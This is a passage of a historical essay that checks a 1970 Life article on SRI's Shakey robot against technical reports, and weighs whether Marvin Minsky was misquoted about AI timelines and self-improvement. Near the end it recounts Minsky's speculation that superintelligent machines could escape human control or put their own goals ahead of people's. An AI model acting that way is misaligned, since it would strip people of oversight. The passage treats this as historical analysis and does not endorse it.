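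The planner was probably QA3. STRIPS did not replace it until about 1970, and Nilsson describes no other planner before then. The plan was also just short enough for QA3, since the task needs three main actions and Nilsson put QA3's limit at two or three. But this is an inference from dates, since Nilsson does not name the planner that Coles used. He does write that Coles's program translated English commands into logical statements for STRIPS, which could suggest that STRIPS was the planner. But Coles presented that program at a conference in May 1969, before STRIPS was running, so Nilsson was presumably describing how the system worked later.

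The notation with add and delete lists makes the ramp task easy to follow, even though the working planner that used it came after the demonstration. Here is the task in that form, with ordinary English in place of logical formulas and without exact positions:

| Action | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Push the ramp to the platform | Robot is on the floor; ramp is on the floor; robot can push the ramp | Ramp is in its old position; robot is in its old position | Ramp is against the platform; robot is beside the ramp |
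| 2. Roll up the ramp | Robot is on the floor; robot is beside the ramp; ramp is against the platform | Robot is on the floor; robot is beside the ramp | Robot is on the platform |
| 3. Push the box off | Robot is on the platform; box is on the platform; robot can push the box | Box is on the platform | Box is on the floor |

STRIPS would find this plan by working backwards. The goal is for the box to be on the floor, and only the third action has that on its add list. The third action requires the robot to be on the platform, which it isn't, so getting it there becomes a new goal. Only the second action achieves that, and it requires the ramp to be against the platform. The first action puts the ramp there, and all its preconditions are already true, so the robot can start.

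The plan also avoids the problem with QA3. "Box is on the platform" is true at the start, and neither of the first two actions has it on its delete list. It is therefore still true when the robot needs it for the third action, and nobody has to write a statement saying so.

Darrach was impressed that the robot went to fetch a ramp that nobody had mentioned, and he was right to be. The program worked out the order of the three steps itself, so nobody needed to type them in. But the researchers had already programmed the planner with the facts that ramps existed, that the robot could push them and that it could roll up one to reach a platform. Darrach described the robot as thinking the same thought as he was, which suggests that it had noticed the size of its own wheels. The planner didn't need to consider the wheels, because rolling up a ramp was the only action on its list that would put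 the robot on a platform.

### Four miles an hour

At four miles an hour, a brisk walking pace, Shakey would have covered a kilometre in a little over nine minutes. But Feigenbaum estimated, in the recollections that Kuipers and colleagues published, that Shakey "probably never made it to one kilometer" in its whole life.

Feigenbaum was guessing, and he worked at Stanford University, not at SRI. A short total distance also doesn't prove a low speed, since a fast machine could have spent most of its time standing still. The technical reports that Nilsson reprinted offer better evidence. Explaining the design of the basic movement commands, the researchers wrote that "the robot moves very slowly", so they let a program continue with other work while the robot was still moving. They had no reason to understate the robot's speed in a technical report, and they would have had little reason to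 design the commands this way if it had moved at walking pace.

The reprinted passages do not include a top speed for Shakey, but the Stanford Cart, another robot of the period, gives some idea of what was possible. The cart was a four-wheeled vehicle with a television camera at Stanford's AI laboratory. According to Nilsson's history, an upgraded version could follow a white line on the road at about 0.8 miles an hour under controlled lighting. Darrach's figure for Shakey is five times as fast, and Shakey was supposedly searching rooms as it went. By 1979 Hans Moravec had got the cart to cross a cluttered room without human help. It moved a metre at a time, and each metre took 10 to 15 minutes because the cart had to stop, take pictures and compute a new path.

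Computation time is also a reason to doubt the five seconds that Shakey supposedly spent facing the platform. STRIPS took about two minutes to produce a typical six-step plan on the PDP-10. A three-step plan should be quicker, but in 1969 the robot had a slower computer and a less efficient planner, and the vision programs also needed time. A pause that short would make sense if the computer had made its plan before the robot entered the room, but then Darrach did not see the robot discover the problem, as he thought he had.

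### The search along the corridor

The corridor is doubtful for another reason. Nilsson's reprinted reports explain that the team changed how Shakey stored information partly "to expand the robot's experimental environment to include several rooms with their connecting hallways". This change was part of the new system, which was still unfinished when Life published the article. It suggests that the 1969 version, which did the ramp task, could not search a series of rooms along a corridor.

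The team was certainly interested in corridors. A paper of October 1970 on analysing pictures, which Nilsson also reprinted, includes three corridor scenes. Three years earlier, Maguire and Arnold (1967) had described Rosen's plans in *Intelligent robots*, a report for the trade magazine Electronics. Once the vehicle was working, he hoped to send it into the hallway of the SRI building to fetch a waste basket from one numbered room and deliver it to another, finding the rooms for itself. Rosen stressed that this was an advanced task for a simple machine, joking, "Can a dog do as well?" He didn't know when it would be possible.

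Darrach's corridor scene is very close to that hope, apart from the waste basket. Perhaps the scientist who showed him round explained what the robot would soon do, and Darrach reported it as something it already did. No direct evidence supports this, but it would explain why a detailed and confident description doesn't match the actual system.

### The child, the analogy and the ego

Darrach wrote that the ramp task "would tax the talents of a lively 4-year-old". That may be a reasonable comment on that one puzzle, and he did not claim that Shakey was as intelligent as a child. The comparison is still misleading, because a four-year-old can recognise a ramp of any colour in a messy room, and can also talk, climb stairs and open a box. Shakey could solve the puzzle only with specially painted objects under special lights. Coles's own comparison, with McCarthy's monkey, was only about a type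 of reasoning.

The claim about analogy has less basis. Darrach wrote that Shakey was "learning to think by analogy", and his example was a future version with legs that knew how to use a ramp and so could quickly work out how to use steps. The closest the project came to this was a way of reusing plans. If STRIPS had made a plan to go from one position to another, a program could replace the positions with variables and save the result as a plan for going from any position to any other. This was a real form of learning, and the team was developing it at about the time of the article. But it only allowed the robot to repeat the same actions with different places and objects, so a plan for rolling up ramps would not have helped it climb steps, which requires lifting a leg.

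Darrach's "ego" was a real part of Shakey's software with a misleading name. In his account the ego, "or executive faculty", started and stopped the other parts of the system, checked that they were working together, and sent instructions to the motors once the robot had a plan. SRI's researchers called the top level of their software the "executive", and PLANEX did very much what he described. But "ego" makes a program for supervising plans sound like a self. Darrach also called it one of five "systems of circuitry" that corresponded to human faculties, when it was a program running on a general-purpose computer.

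Darrach was more accurate about language. He wrote that Shakey understood about 100 words of written English and that the computer translated them into a code and then into formulas. Coles's program did translate simple English commands into logic, though the researchers made the task easier by using the system's own names for objects and places, as in "Use BOX2 to block door DPDPCLK from room RCLK". A vocabulary of 100 words is plausible for such a program.

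A few smaller mistakes suggest that nobody at Life checked the article very carefully. Darrach wrote that "Ronald Turing" had proved 33 years earlier that a computer, like a brain, could process any kind of information. He meant Alan Turing, whose 1936 paper showed that a single machine, with the right instructions, could carry out any computation that any other machine of its type could. The paper did not prove anything about brains. Darrach also wrote that Shakey lacked only taste and hearing, wrongly implying that it had a sense of smell.

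### Months alone on the moon

Darrach wrote that Shakey, given "the right devices" and some basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth, gathering rocks, drilling cores, taking photographs and even deciding to lay planks across crevices. He made this claim in his own voice, but readers would probably assume the example came from Rosen, Nilsson and Raphael, because he had just written that they thought the robot capable of much more sophisticated routines.

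The article had some basis for mentioning the moon, because NASA was helping to pay for the robot by then. Raphael (1970), in *Research and Applications*, reported to the agency on the project's work up to October 1970. A vehicle that could control itself would also be useful on the moon, because a radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to get there and back. James Adams, a Stanford graduate student who experimented with an early version of the Stanford Cart in the 1960s, found that with such a delay a person could not reliably steer it at more than about 0.2 miles an hour.

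Shakey could not have done anything on Darrach's list except perhaps take photographs. It had no arm for picking up rocks or planks, and it could move only on nearly flat surfaces. Its vision programs relied on painted boxes, baseboards and a room almost free of shadows. Its computer was too large to travel with it, and leaving the computer on Earth would have brought back the radio delay. "The right devices" would have had to include a new body, a new vision system and a computer small enough to carry.

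The planning software was not ready to run alone for months either. In a report on Shakey that Nilsson quotes, SRI's researchers described the usual setting for robot experiments as "a dull sort of place" where only the robot caused changes. They said the robots in these experiments were easily confused and could not accept a second problem until they had finished the first. Nilsson thought practical uses for robots with Shakey's abilities would need much more research and better computers. This also counts against Darrach's claim that Shakey could work in warehouses, libraries and assembly lines "with very little change".

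### What Darrach may have seen

Darrach claimed to have watched Shakey solve the ramp problem, calling it "the task I saw him perform". He gave no date for his visit, and none of the SRI accounts mentions what the team showed him. If he went in 1970, he arrived after the ramp task had succeeded and while the researchers were replacing the computer and most of the programs that had made it possible. They might still have been able to repeat it for a visitor, but the later he came, the less likely a live run was.

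Darrach seems to have combined the memory of Shakey's new computer with a task that the robot had performed using the old one. He wrote that Shakey's computer had a capacity of more than 7 million bits. (Cyberneticzoo's transcript has 1 million, a copying error.) That is consistent with the new computer, the PDP-10 in Nilsson's technical note, which had 192 × 1,024 words of 36 bits each, or 7,077,888 bits (less than a megabyte).

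He may have seen a film. The well-known one, *Shakey: An Experiment in Robot Planning and Learning*, dates from 1972, two years after the article. But Cyberneticzoo has a photograph of someone filming the robot while it was under construction, so earlier footage must have existed. Visitors' memories don't help much in telling films from live demonstrations. Bill Gates, who saw a film of Shakey and visited the laboratory while he was in high school, later recalled that the robot "decided to move things around so it could go up a ramp", but did not make clear whether he had seen this on film or in person.

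Darrach could also have watched separate demonstrations, such as a drive down the corridor and a run with the ramp, and combined them. This would explain the mixture of accurate and doubtful details better than a film would, but it has no more documentary support. Darrach's wording is inconsistent with a film, since he wrote that he hurried after the robot and stared at the platform when it did. Either SRI gave him a demonstration like this during the rewrite, or he combined several things he had seen and heard into one scene and put himself in it.

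## How researchers responded to the article

AI researchers could object to Darrach's article on three grounds: he had misdescribed the robot, he had printed a timetable that was far too short, and his talk of machines taking over was foolish or harmful. A researcher could hold one of these views without the others. For example, someone who knew that Shakey was slow and easily confused might still have expected a human-level machine by 1985, and a researcher who found that forecast absurd might still have worried about losing control in the long run.

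Darrach printed the earliest objections in the article. Researchers who disagreed with Minsky's timetable told Darrach "give us 15 years," and engineers who objected to talk of independent machines complained of "cybernetic hoopla." They were responding to ideas that Darrach had put to them or heard about, since the article did not exist yet. Peter Hart commented on the article itself while recalling Shakey at the 2015 celebration, 45 years after publication. He did not mention whether anyone at SRI complained to Life at the time.

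### Whether researchers disagreed only about the date

Darrach wrote that everyone he consulted agreed that a human-level machine would come, though many thought Minsky's date was too early. The 1972 poll that Donald Michie reported is the best available test of his claim.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts counts 63 respondents, not 67, so perhaps four people skipped the question about human-level machines. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives the median answer as 50 years, or 2022. By the percentages Muehlhauser reports, about 17 of the 63 expected human-level machines within 20 years, about 20 expected them in 20 to 50 years, and about 26 expected them to take longer.

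The respondents apparently had only five answers to choose from. Grace points out that some who chose 50 years might have chosen 35 if they could, so the true median may have been a good deal earlier than 2022. But this gives Darrach little support, because someone who expected the machine in 15 years had no reason to choose an answer above 20. The respondents disagreed too widely for the dispute to be only about whether Minsky was "somewhat wishful".

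The poll is less useful for checking whether everyone agreed that the machine would ever come. The three groups add up to everyone who answered, so anyone who expected no such machine must have chosen the longest period or left the question blank. Some of the 26 may have meant 2030 and others never. The doubters Darrach mentioned are better evidence.

Darrach's choice of laboratories may not be the only reason he heard so much optimism. Grace offers another while discussing a collection of old AI predictions assembled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk. The collection contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980, and they suggest that early researchers were extremely optimistic. But these were public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than survey answers. Darrach was also collecting public statements, and a researcher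 who was happy to talk to Life was probably more enthusiastic than a colleague who only answered a survey.

At least one person from the Shakey project seems to have known how divided the field was. MIRI's collection lists a second early survey under the names Firschein and Coles, and Coles is almost certainly the man who set up Shakey's ramp task. Grace found that the entry was apparently an accidental copy of Michie's results, which Firschein and Coles had mentioned in their own paper. So a researcher who had worked with Shakey was soon citing a poll with a median of fifty years. This doesn't show what he thought of Darrach's article, and the poll may have had nothing to do with it.

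### Raphael on the opposite mistake

Bertram Raphael published *The Thinking Computer*, a popular book about AI, in 1976, and a computing anthology reprinted part of it a year later (Raphael, 1977). He was bothered by a public misunderstanding that was nearly the opposite of a fear of machine takeover. Many people, he wrote, believed that computers were inherently stupid and thought it ridiculous even to suggest making them smarter, so most people never considered how smarter computers might help them. He blamed two premises that he called widely accepted but basically untrue, which he discussed as "The Arithmetic Myth" and "The Stupid Computer Myth".

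Darrach had attacked much the same belief, writing that Shakey contradicted the "soothing conventional view" of the computer as "just a glorified abacus". So both men thought the public underrated computers, but Raphael was concerned that people would never get the help computers could give, while Darrach thought they were failing to notice a danger.

Raphael does not mention Life in that passage, so it can't count as a reply to the article. But he was a leading member of the Shakey team, and he wrote in 1976 that most people thought computers hopelessly stupid. This is some evidence that Darrach's article had not left the country in lasting fear of them. It was only one man's impression, however, and Raphael was trying to sell his book to the people he thought were mistaken.

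### Hart's objection to the tone

Peter Hart's comment is short and mild. He called the article "a big story about Shakey" in a popular magazine and wrote that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit". His only example was the subtitle, "The fascinating and fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own." Magazine editors often write subtitles, so Darrach may not have written it.

Hart objected to the article's tone, particularly the fear in it, but his one amused sentence does not refute the article. In the recollections that Kuipers and colleagues published, he does not correct Darrach's account of the robot's speed or its search along the corridor, and he does not mention Minsky or the forecast.

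Hart then compared Darrach with other critics of the time. He put Darrach at one end of the range and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought AI impossible, at the other. He placed labour leaders worried about factory jobs somewhere between them.

The arrangement is useful because it shows that these critics could not all be right. If Dreyfus was correct, nobody needed to fear a machine with a mind of its own. The labour leaders did not have to take a side in that dispute, because their worry assumed the least about the technology: a robot could put a welder out of work without having anything like general intelligence.

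Rosen dismissed all of them as "naysayers" and thought the best response was to push onward. The word fits Dreyfus reasonably well but fits Darrach badly, because he feared the research would succeed. A promise to push onward would hardly have reassured him. Rosen may have had better answers in private, but the one Hart remembered does not address the argument about control.

Hart told the story of the article shortly before a series of anecdotes about puzzled visitors to the laboratory. In one, a government auditor asked whether SRI had really received billions of "packets of bits", and then whether any of the bits showed tarnish or corrosion. By 2015, at least, Hart seems to have remembered Darrach as another outsider who had got the wrong idea.

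He was being fair about the robot. In 1970 Shakey could fail because of a shadow, and it was no threat to anyone. But the most alarming passages of the article were about future machines in charge of an economy or a nuclear arsenal, and Shakey's weaknesses have little bearing on those. The answers about takeover in Michie's poll showed that journalists were not the only people who worried about such machines.

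### The researchers' part in the description

Shakey's builders later described a much less capable machine than Darrach had. Hart wrote that its mechanical abilities and software both fell short of the team's "initial aspirations", some of which took decades to achieve and others of which were still research problems in 2015. Feigenbaum remembered a film in which the robot "slowly and laboriously" built up models of its surroundings and made its way round obstacles to the far side of one large room, whereas Darrach had described it whirring "briskly" from place to place.

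Nilsson (2010) wrote at length about Shakey in his history and was frank about the robot's limits. His chapter on Shakey contradicts Darrach on many points, but it does not mention the Life article, so it is not a response to him. Nilsson was wary of exaggeration in general. He recalled arguing in 1983 with Roger Schank, who worked on programs for understanding language, because Schank wanted to make "more grandiose claims" for his programs than Nilsson was prepared to believe, or to make for SRI's programs.

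Still, if Darrach quoted people accurately, some of the article's most excited language came from SRI, including the phrase "the first electronic person". Another SRI scientist told Darrach that if you kept moving the platform while the robot was trying to push a ramp up to it, you got a "strange prickling" at the back of your neck when you realised that you were "being hunted by an intelligent machine". According to a caption, the scientists casually called the robot "he", and one said they had discussed making a female Shaky but had enough problems already.

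Some of this was obviously joking, and it would have appealed to a film critic looking for a character. The story about the platform also reflected a real ability. Shakey's programs did retry after failures, which was useful but didn't mean the robot was hunting anyone. Nilsson describes a later experiment in which the researchers put an unexpected obstacle in the robot's way as it went to another room, and it found a different route.

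The name "Shakey" was a joke about how the robot shook whenever it stopped abruptly, and one of the researchers thought it too disrespectful. The team was more solemn in its proposals, and in 1964 it promised the Defense Department research that would ultimately lead to machines for tasks "presently considered to require human intelligence". The ambition in Darrach's article was the team's own, though he described part of it as already achieved.

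A writer could describe Shakey to the general public without doing that. *1967*, Cyberneticzoo's page about the robot, reproduces an undated caption from around the same time. Its writer described Shakey groping forward, following a dead-end path, feeling obstacles with its whiskers and finally zigzagging to its goal. The writer added that SRI's scientists thought such machines "could someday explore dangerous environments", perhaps on Mars. This is close to Darrach's story about months alone on the moon, but it adds the important word "someday". The similarity also makes it more likely that Darrach's idea came from the laboratory.

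When the veterans met in 2015, they complained more about neglect than about exaggeration. Feigenbaum thought historians had given Shakey the recognition it deserved but the field of AI had not. Hart recalled that the most prestigious journals had rejected the paper on A*, the team's route-finding method. He suspected editors had sent it to mathematicians, who were unimpressed because the proofs applied only to networks with a finite number of points. The difference between ten points and ten trillion meant little to a mathematician but was enormous for someone who had to run the search on a computer. A less famous engineering journal eventually published the paper. The Life article, which gave the robot far more publicity, did not mention A* by name.

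### The article and the project's funding

Shakey lost its funding about two years after the article appeared. No account from the people involved connects the two events, although Darrach had been hard on the Pentagon. Hart discussed both within a few paragraphs of each other, and he attributed the end of the project to a changed funding climate that had made the research "unsupportable".

Nilsson writes that SRI had "grand plans" for more work on the robot, but its sponsor, ARPA, "demurred". The agency had begun to emphasise applications in the early 1970s, and basic research on robots was among the work that lost support. The decision disappointed the team, particularly Earl Sacerdoti, a graduate student who had hoped to use his new planning methods on Shakey.

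The SRI researchers then persuaded the agency to pay for a different project with "obvious military relevance", which they called the computer-based consultant. According to Nilsson, it largely continued the work on Shakey, including the planning and vision, except that a human would carry out the tasks instead of a robot.

The agency's funding choices are the best evidence against the idea that Darrach frightened it. He had warned about machines that reason and make decisions, and the agency kept paying for research into such machines. It stopped paying for the wheeled body, the least frightening part of the system. That decision fits a concern about usefulness, since a sponsor worried about a machine takeover would probably have cut the reasoning research and kept the body.

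The dates are weaker evidence. The team went on to finish the second version of Shakey, so the article did not stop work suddenly. But research contracts often run for a year or more, and an offended sponsor might have waited for one to end. Raphael's summary, which *1967* condenses, says that research on laboratory robots in general declined markedly from about 1971, within months of the article. The article and the new emphasis on applications could explain that timing equally well. Shakey stood idle for a while, was last demonstrated publicly in the summer of 1973, and was then retired.

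The article may have done harm less directly, by raising expectations that researchers could not meet. By 1973 they were certainly thinking about outside criticism. Bob Balzer, who chaired the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, discussed it that summer in the SIGART Newsletter (1973), which Richard Fikes of the Shakey team was helping to edit. Balzer's most notable example was a report by the British mathematician James Lighthill, who had found the field's results disappointing. Balzer thought that such criticism, "though perhaps for the wrong reasons", gave researchers a chance to step back and evaluate what they had accomplished.

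A sponsor who believed Darrach's fear in 1970 that AI would soon achieve too much might well have agreed with Lighthill's complaint three years later that it had achieved too little. But there is no evidence that anyone at ARPA got their expectations from Life, and they had much better sources. Nilsson and his colleagues had been travelling to the agency's office in the Pentagon since 1964, and SRI sent its sponsors regular technical reports in which the researchers admitted what the robot could not do.

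## Whether Minsky was misquoted

Minsky denied making the forecast, apparently as soon as he saw it in print. Muehlhauser traced the denial to two histories of AI and a collection about the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. These books leave little doubt that Minsky was angry, but it is much less clear which quotations he rejected. The evidence differs for the predicted date, the rapid self-improvement and the pets remark.

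### What Minsky denied

The earliest account is in Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, first published in 1979. In the table of contents, she attributed Shakey's fame to "some scurrilous publicity". In the chapter, which Muehlhauser quotes, she wrote that AI researchers felt they were the victims of "outright lies", and that Minsky wrote "a long rebuttal and denial of quotations attributed to him". The plural "quotations" suggests that he disputed more than one, but she did not list them there.

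In his 1993 history, Daniel Crevier quoted the forecast and reported that, after seeing it in print, Minsky "vehemently denied having made it" and issued a letter denouncing the article. In an interview that David Stork published in 1997, Minsky himself said the quotation was "made up".

All three accounts seem to come from Minsky, so they are not independent. It is also unclear who received his rebuttal, which he may have sent to Life, to ARPA or to his colleagues in general. In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy and what it said.

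The missing text matters because Minsky could have had several honest reasons to deny the sentence that Life printed. He may have said nothing of the kind, given those years for a much less capable machine, or said that three years would be enough if researchers first solved some hard problem.

None of the three accounts mentions the pets remark. McCorduck uses a plural that may include it, but Crevier ties the denial to the forecast, as does Muehlhauser in introducing the Stork interview. This evidence does not establish that Minsky disowned the pets remark.

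If Crevier had the timing right, Minsky denied the forecast about three years before its earliest date, so he can't have been making excuses for a failed prediction. He might still have wanted to disown the article, even if its quotations were accurate. Life had just told millions of readers that he thought the Pentagon did not understand the dangers of the research it was paying for, and in December he and Papert were asking ARPA for more money.

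### Minsky's memory of his own views

In the Stork interview, Minsky also said that around 1970 he "believed in realism". He explained this with John McCarthy's remark that really hard work would produce an intelligent system in "from four to four hundred years".

The earliest trace of this remark from Minsky that Muehlhauser found was a 1981 article that reported Minsky quoting McCarthy. McCarthy had said something similar in 1977, when he estimated five to 500 years and said that the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. There is good evidence that Minsky liked this answer by 1981, but none that he was giving it in 1970.

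In an interview on Web of Stories, Minsky told a similar story about the mid-1960s, when Stanley Kubrick asked him whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. Minsky said he had expected their voices to be very good by then, but "I doubt that they'll understand what they're saying very well". He added that this had turned out to be true. If he believed that in the 1960s, he could hardly have expected a machine to read Shakespeare by 1978.

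But in 1967 Minsky wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A generation from 1967 ends in the 1990s, and understanding speech is a large part of intellect to leave out. He seems to have later remembered himself as more cautious than he had been. This makes what he told Stork 27 years after the article less reliable, but it doesn't affect the rebuttal he wrote when the conversation was still fresh.

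### Darrach as a reporter

The most damaging evidence against Darrach comes from Bertram Raphael, one of the three men he had named as heads of the Shakey project. Raphael told McCorduck that the team had been "completely taken in" by Darrach's sincerity and his interest in their work. Raphael said they were switching computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and "never demonstrated anything for him".

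If Raphael was right, the opening scene of the article never happened. SRI's technical reports support him on the main point, since they show the team busy with the new computer and its programs from late 1969 until early 1971. In the scene, the robot also moves several times faster than it plausibly could. An honest mistake could explain the reporter's error about the speed, but not his account of hurrying down a corridor after a robot that nobody ran for him.

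Both accounts still call for some caution, because Raphael was remembering an article that had embarrassed him and McCorduck was close to the people who felt wronged. She dedicated her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), partly to Edward Feigenbaum as the "dearest of friends" and counted Minsky among the men she had known for half a century. But the technical reports were written at the time, for sponsors, by people who were not thinking about a dispute with Life.

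Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations "were imaginary or completely out of context". He did not say which were invented and which were real words taken out of context, at least in the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces. There is also no sign that he was present when Darrach talked to Minsky. He was in a good position to judge the remarks from SRI, such as the one about "being hunted by an intelligent machine", and those now look doubtful. Darrach did not name the speakers of several of these remarks, so no particular person could deny having made them.

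Darrach may not have been the only person at Life who changed the wording. Someone there printed a sentence of his about computer malice in quotation marks as a heading. On the issue's contents page, Time Inc. (1970) cut "fascinating and" from the subtitle, leaving "the fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own". Such changes are ordinary magazine practice, but they show that editors made the wording more frightening after Darrach had handed in his article. An editor could have cut a "perhaps" from the forecast in the same way.

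Other evidence favours Darrach. He quoted Minsky directly, and inventing the forecast from nothing would have been reckless because such a famous professor was certain to hear about it. In the next paragraph, Darrach reported that many other researchers thought the timetable "somewhat wishful", which he had little reason to do if he had made up the prediction to frighten people.

Those checks would be strong evidence if anyone else had confirmed them, because they would show that several researchers heard the forecast attributed to Minsky before publication and thought it too early but not unbelievable. But the only evidence for the checks is Darrach's word, and he named none of the researchers. He invented a robot chase, so he could also have invented the telephone calls. Muehlhauser's account of the dispute includes no reply from Darrach and mentions no notes or recording of the interview,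 so the only way to judge each quotation is by how well it fits what Minsky said elsewhere.

At least one of the less famous quotations seems plausible. Darrach quoted Minsky as calling the brain a computer "made out of meat", and McCorduck later used "Meat Machines" as the title of her chapter on the growing belief that brains are a kind of machine. This suggests that Darrach listened to how people in the field talked, though he may have altered what he heard.

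### When Darrach spoke to Minsky

Darrach gave Minsky's age as 42 instead of 43, which is a small clue to the date of the interview. Anyone who knew only Minsky's birth year, 1927, would have subtracted it from 1970 and got 43. The 42 more likely came from Minsky himself, or from a description of him, before his 43rd birthday.

An interview before Minsky's birthday on 9 August would have taken place at least 103 days before the article appeared. Yet Darrach wrote that Minsky had "recently" told him about the human-level machine, and reported that Minsky and Papert had started work on nursery rhymes "this fall". Perhaps the two men said in the summer that they were about to begin the project. Or Darrach may have talked to Minsky more than once, in which case a quotation that reads as one speech could combine remarks made months apart.

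The clue is weak, because Life printed "Ronald Turing" and could easily have got an age wrong by mistake too. If the gap was real, though, it made mistakes more likely. Without a tape, Darrach would have been turning notes from the summer into complete sentences in the autumn, and could easily have lost qualifications.

### The date of three to eight years

Minsky made or repeated several predictions on the record, and the Life forecast does not fit among them:

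| Year | What Minsky said | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime | None |
| 1964 | Computers will be smarter than people in many ways in thirty years, after a great deal of work | 1994 |
| 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1992 to 1997, if a generation is 25 to 30 years |
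| 1970 (Life) | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years | 1973 to 1978 |
| 1981 | McCarthy's estimate of "four to 400 years" | 1985 to 2381 |

If Minsky made the 1970 forecast sincerely, he would have had to cut his estimate from around 25 years to at most eight between 1967 and 1970, then abandon the new estimate by 1981. He could have changed his mind, especially at such an exciting time to work on AI. But he and Papert were only just starting to teach a computer nursery rhymes, so it seems unlikely that he thought a computer could be reading Shakespeare in three years.

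Minsky was usually confident that intelligent machines would come but vague about when. In 1961 he called himself "very optimistic about the eventual outcome." In the 1966 Scientific American article he wrote that it was hard to say how close researchers were to programs that could really improve themselves. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, argued against the common belief that computers would never really think, but expected it to take a long time to learn enough about common sense to make machines as smart as people. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes him in 1982 calling AI "one of the hardest" problems science had ever undertaken. The 1982 statements may reflect lessons learned in the 1970s, so the earlier ones are better evidence of what he thought in 1970.

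Another small point in Minsky's favour is that he avoided the word "robot" because he thought it sensational, as Maguire and Arnold reported in Electronics in 1967. If he worried about that in a trade magazine, he would presumably have been careful with a reporter from Life. But that care may not have extended to dates, which he had given freely to Fortune three years earlier.

Predicted dates in the 1970s were also less outlandish at the time than they look now. Muehlhauser gives two examples. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would exist in 1978, the last year of the Life forecast. Hans Moravec later claimed that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, which would have been 1973, the first year of the forecast. But these dates came from the early 1960s, when they were 16 and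 10 years away. By 1970 Good had moved his date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

Minsky also held a view that could have led him to say something like the forecast. In a 1961 panel discussion he said that an IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, might be capable of being "as intelligent as man in fairly broad areas" if it had more memory, though he doubted it. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than the 704. If the hardware was already nearly good enough, the missing piece was the right program, which somebody might find in three years or in thirty. Minsky could have mentioned three years as the short end of that range without predicting it.

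This makes a lost condition the most likely kind of misquotation. Minsky's 1964 estimate for a machine that could hold a conversation was five to ten years, conditional on hard work. The Life forecast also spans five years, from three to eight, but has no condition. Perhaps Minsky gave Darrach a similar conditional estimate, possibly for a less capable machine, and Darrach or an editor removed the condition. This is a guess, and there is some evidence against it. Darrach kept many qualifications in Minsky's other quotations, where computers "could" get out of control and people "might" never regain it, whereas the forecast uses only "will" for the future.

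Minsky might have been joking instead. McCarthy's formula of 1.7 Einsteins shows that researchers enjoyed giving absurdly exact answers to people who asked for dates, and Darrach, a film critic, could have missed the tone. "Tell a joke, have a fight" sounds more like Minsky amusing himself than giving a technical specification. But Darrach wrote that Minsky spoke "with quiet certitude". If Minsky was joking, either he kept a straight face or Darrach added the certitude himself, which is quite possible given Raphael's testimony.

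The whole speech was probably condensed. In four sentences, Minsky supposedly gave a date, defined the machine with five examples, and predicted that it would educate itself and surpass genius level. People seldom talk like that, especially on a subject they have been vague about for a decade.

Minsky probably did not make the flat prediction that Life printed, though the odds are no better than about two to one. His early denial and the mismatch with his other dates are stronger evidence than a quotation from a reporter who seems to have invented a demonstration. The main reason for doubt is that Minsky was an optimist and had given journalists short timetables before. It is much less likely that Darrach made up the years without Minsky mentioning any such period to him.

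### Self-improvement in a few months

The next part of the quotation, in which the machine educates itself and soon surpasses everyone, is much closer to what Minsky had published. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the relevant passage.

Minsky thought that before a program could make itself much better, it had to understand, at least roughly, how it solved problems, and be able to tell when a change was an improvement. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not do both. If it had a model of its own workings, it could apply its ordinary problem-solving ability to improving itself. He predicted that programs that could really do this would start a "rapid evolutionary process".

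Darrach's version has the same order of events, in which a machine reaches a threshold and then improves quickly without people doing the work. It also uses the same verb, since Life's machine "will begin" to educate itself. Darrach might have read the 1966 article while preparing for the interview, so the similarity doesn't prove that Minsky repeated the idea to him. But it does mean that the idea Darrach attributed to Minsky was not foreign to Minsky.

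In 1966 the threshold was a program's ability to understand and improve its own methods, while in Life it was the general intelligence of an average person. A machine could have one without the other. An average person in 1970 could not have improved an AI program, and a machine of average ability would not obviously do better unless it also had the model of itself that Minsky described. The 1966 account is more careful because it explains where the improvement would come from.

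The other difference is the timetable. The 1966 passage contains nothing like the "few months" to genius level, or the few more after that. "Rapid" could mean months, but it could also mean decades, which would be rapid by the standards of evolution. Minsky wrote in 1966 that programs could improve only others far simpler than themselves, and in his 1982 essay that researchers still did not know how to make machines improve themselves in interesting ways. He gave no schedule for that ability in either piece.

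In his afterword to the 1984 edition of Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*, Minsky wrote that the ultimate risk came from programs designed to make themselves more and more powerful. By then, he had held the basic idea of self-improving programs for at least 18 years.

So Minsky very likely believed in rapid self-improvement in 1970, and he likely talked to Darrach about it. But the timescale of months appears only in the quotation he called "made up". Darrach might well have added it to explain "rapid" to the readers of Life, or Minsky could have given it as an illustration. There isn't enough evidence to choose between the two with any confidence.

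### Loss of control and the pets remark

Minsky had also raised the question of control in 1966, when he left open whether people could keep "some sort of control of the machines, assuming that we would want to". Either way, he thought the presence of "intellectually superior beings" would utterly change what people did and hoped for.

The aside about whether people would want control suggests a writer who took the loss of control seriously as a possibility but was not sure it would be bad. The Minsky in Darrach's article is more worried. He is "afraid" of a spiral, has warned the Pentagon repeatedly and, in Darrach's words, is "haunted" by what he has done. Darrach wrote that he could tell this from the eyes of men like Minsky, which is weak evidence, especially since Minsky was smiling at the time.

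Minsky's later writing includes both attitudes. In the *True Names* afterword he warned that a slight mistake in the design of very powerful machines could lead them to put their own goals ahead of people's. Just before the pets remark, Darrach had written a very similar sentence about a computer that rated its efficiency above its ethical obligation. He presented it as his own, but he may have been paraphrasing Minsky.

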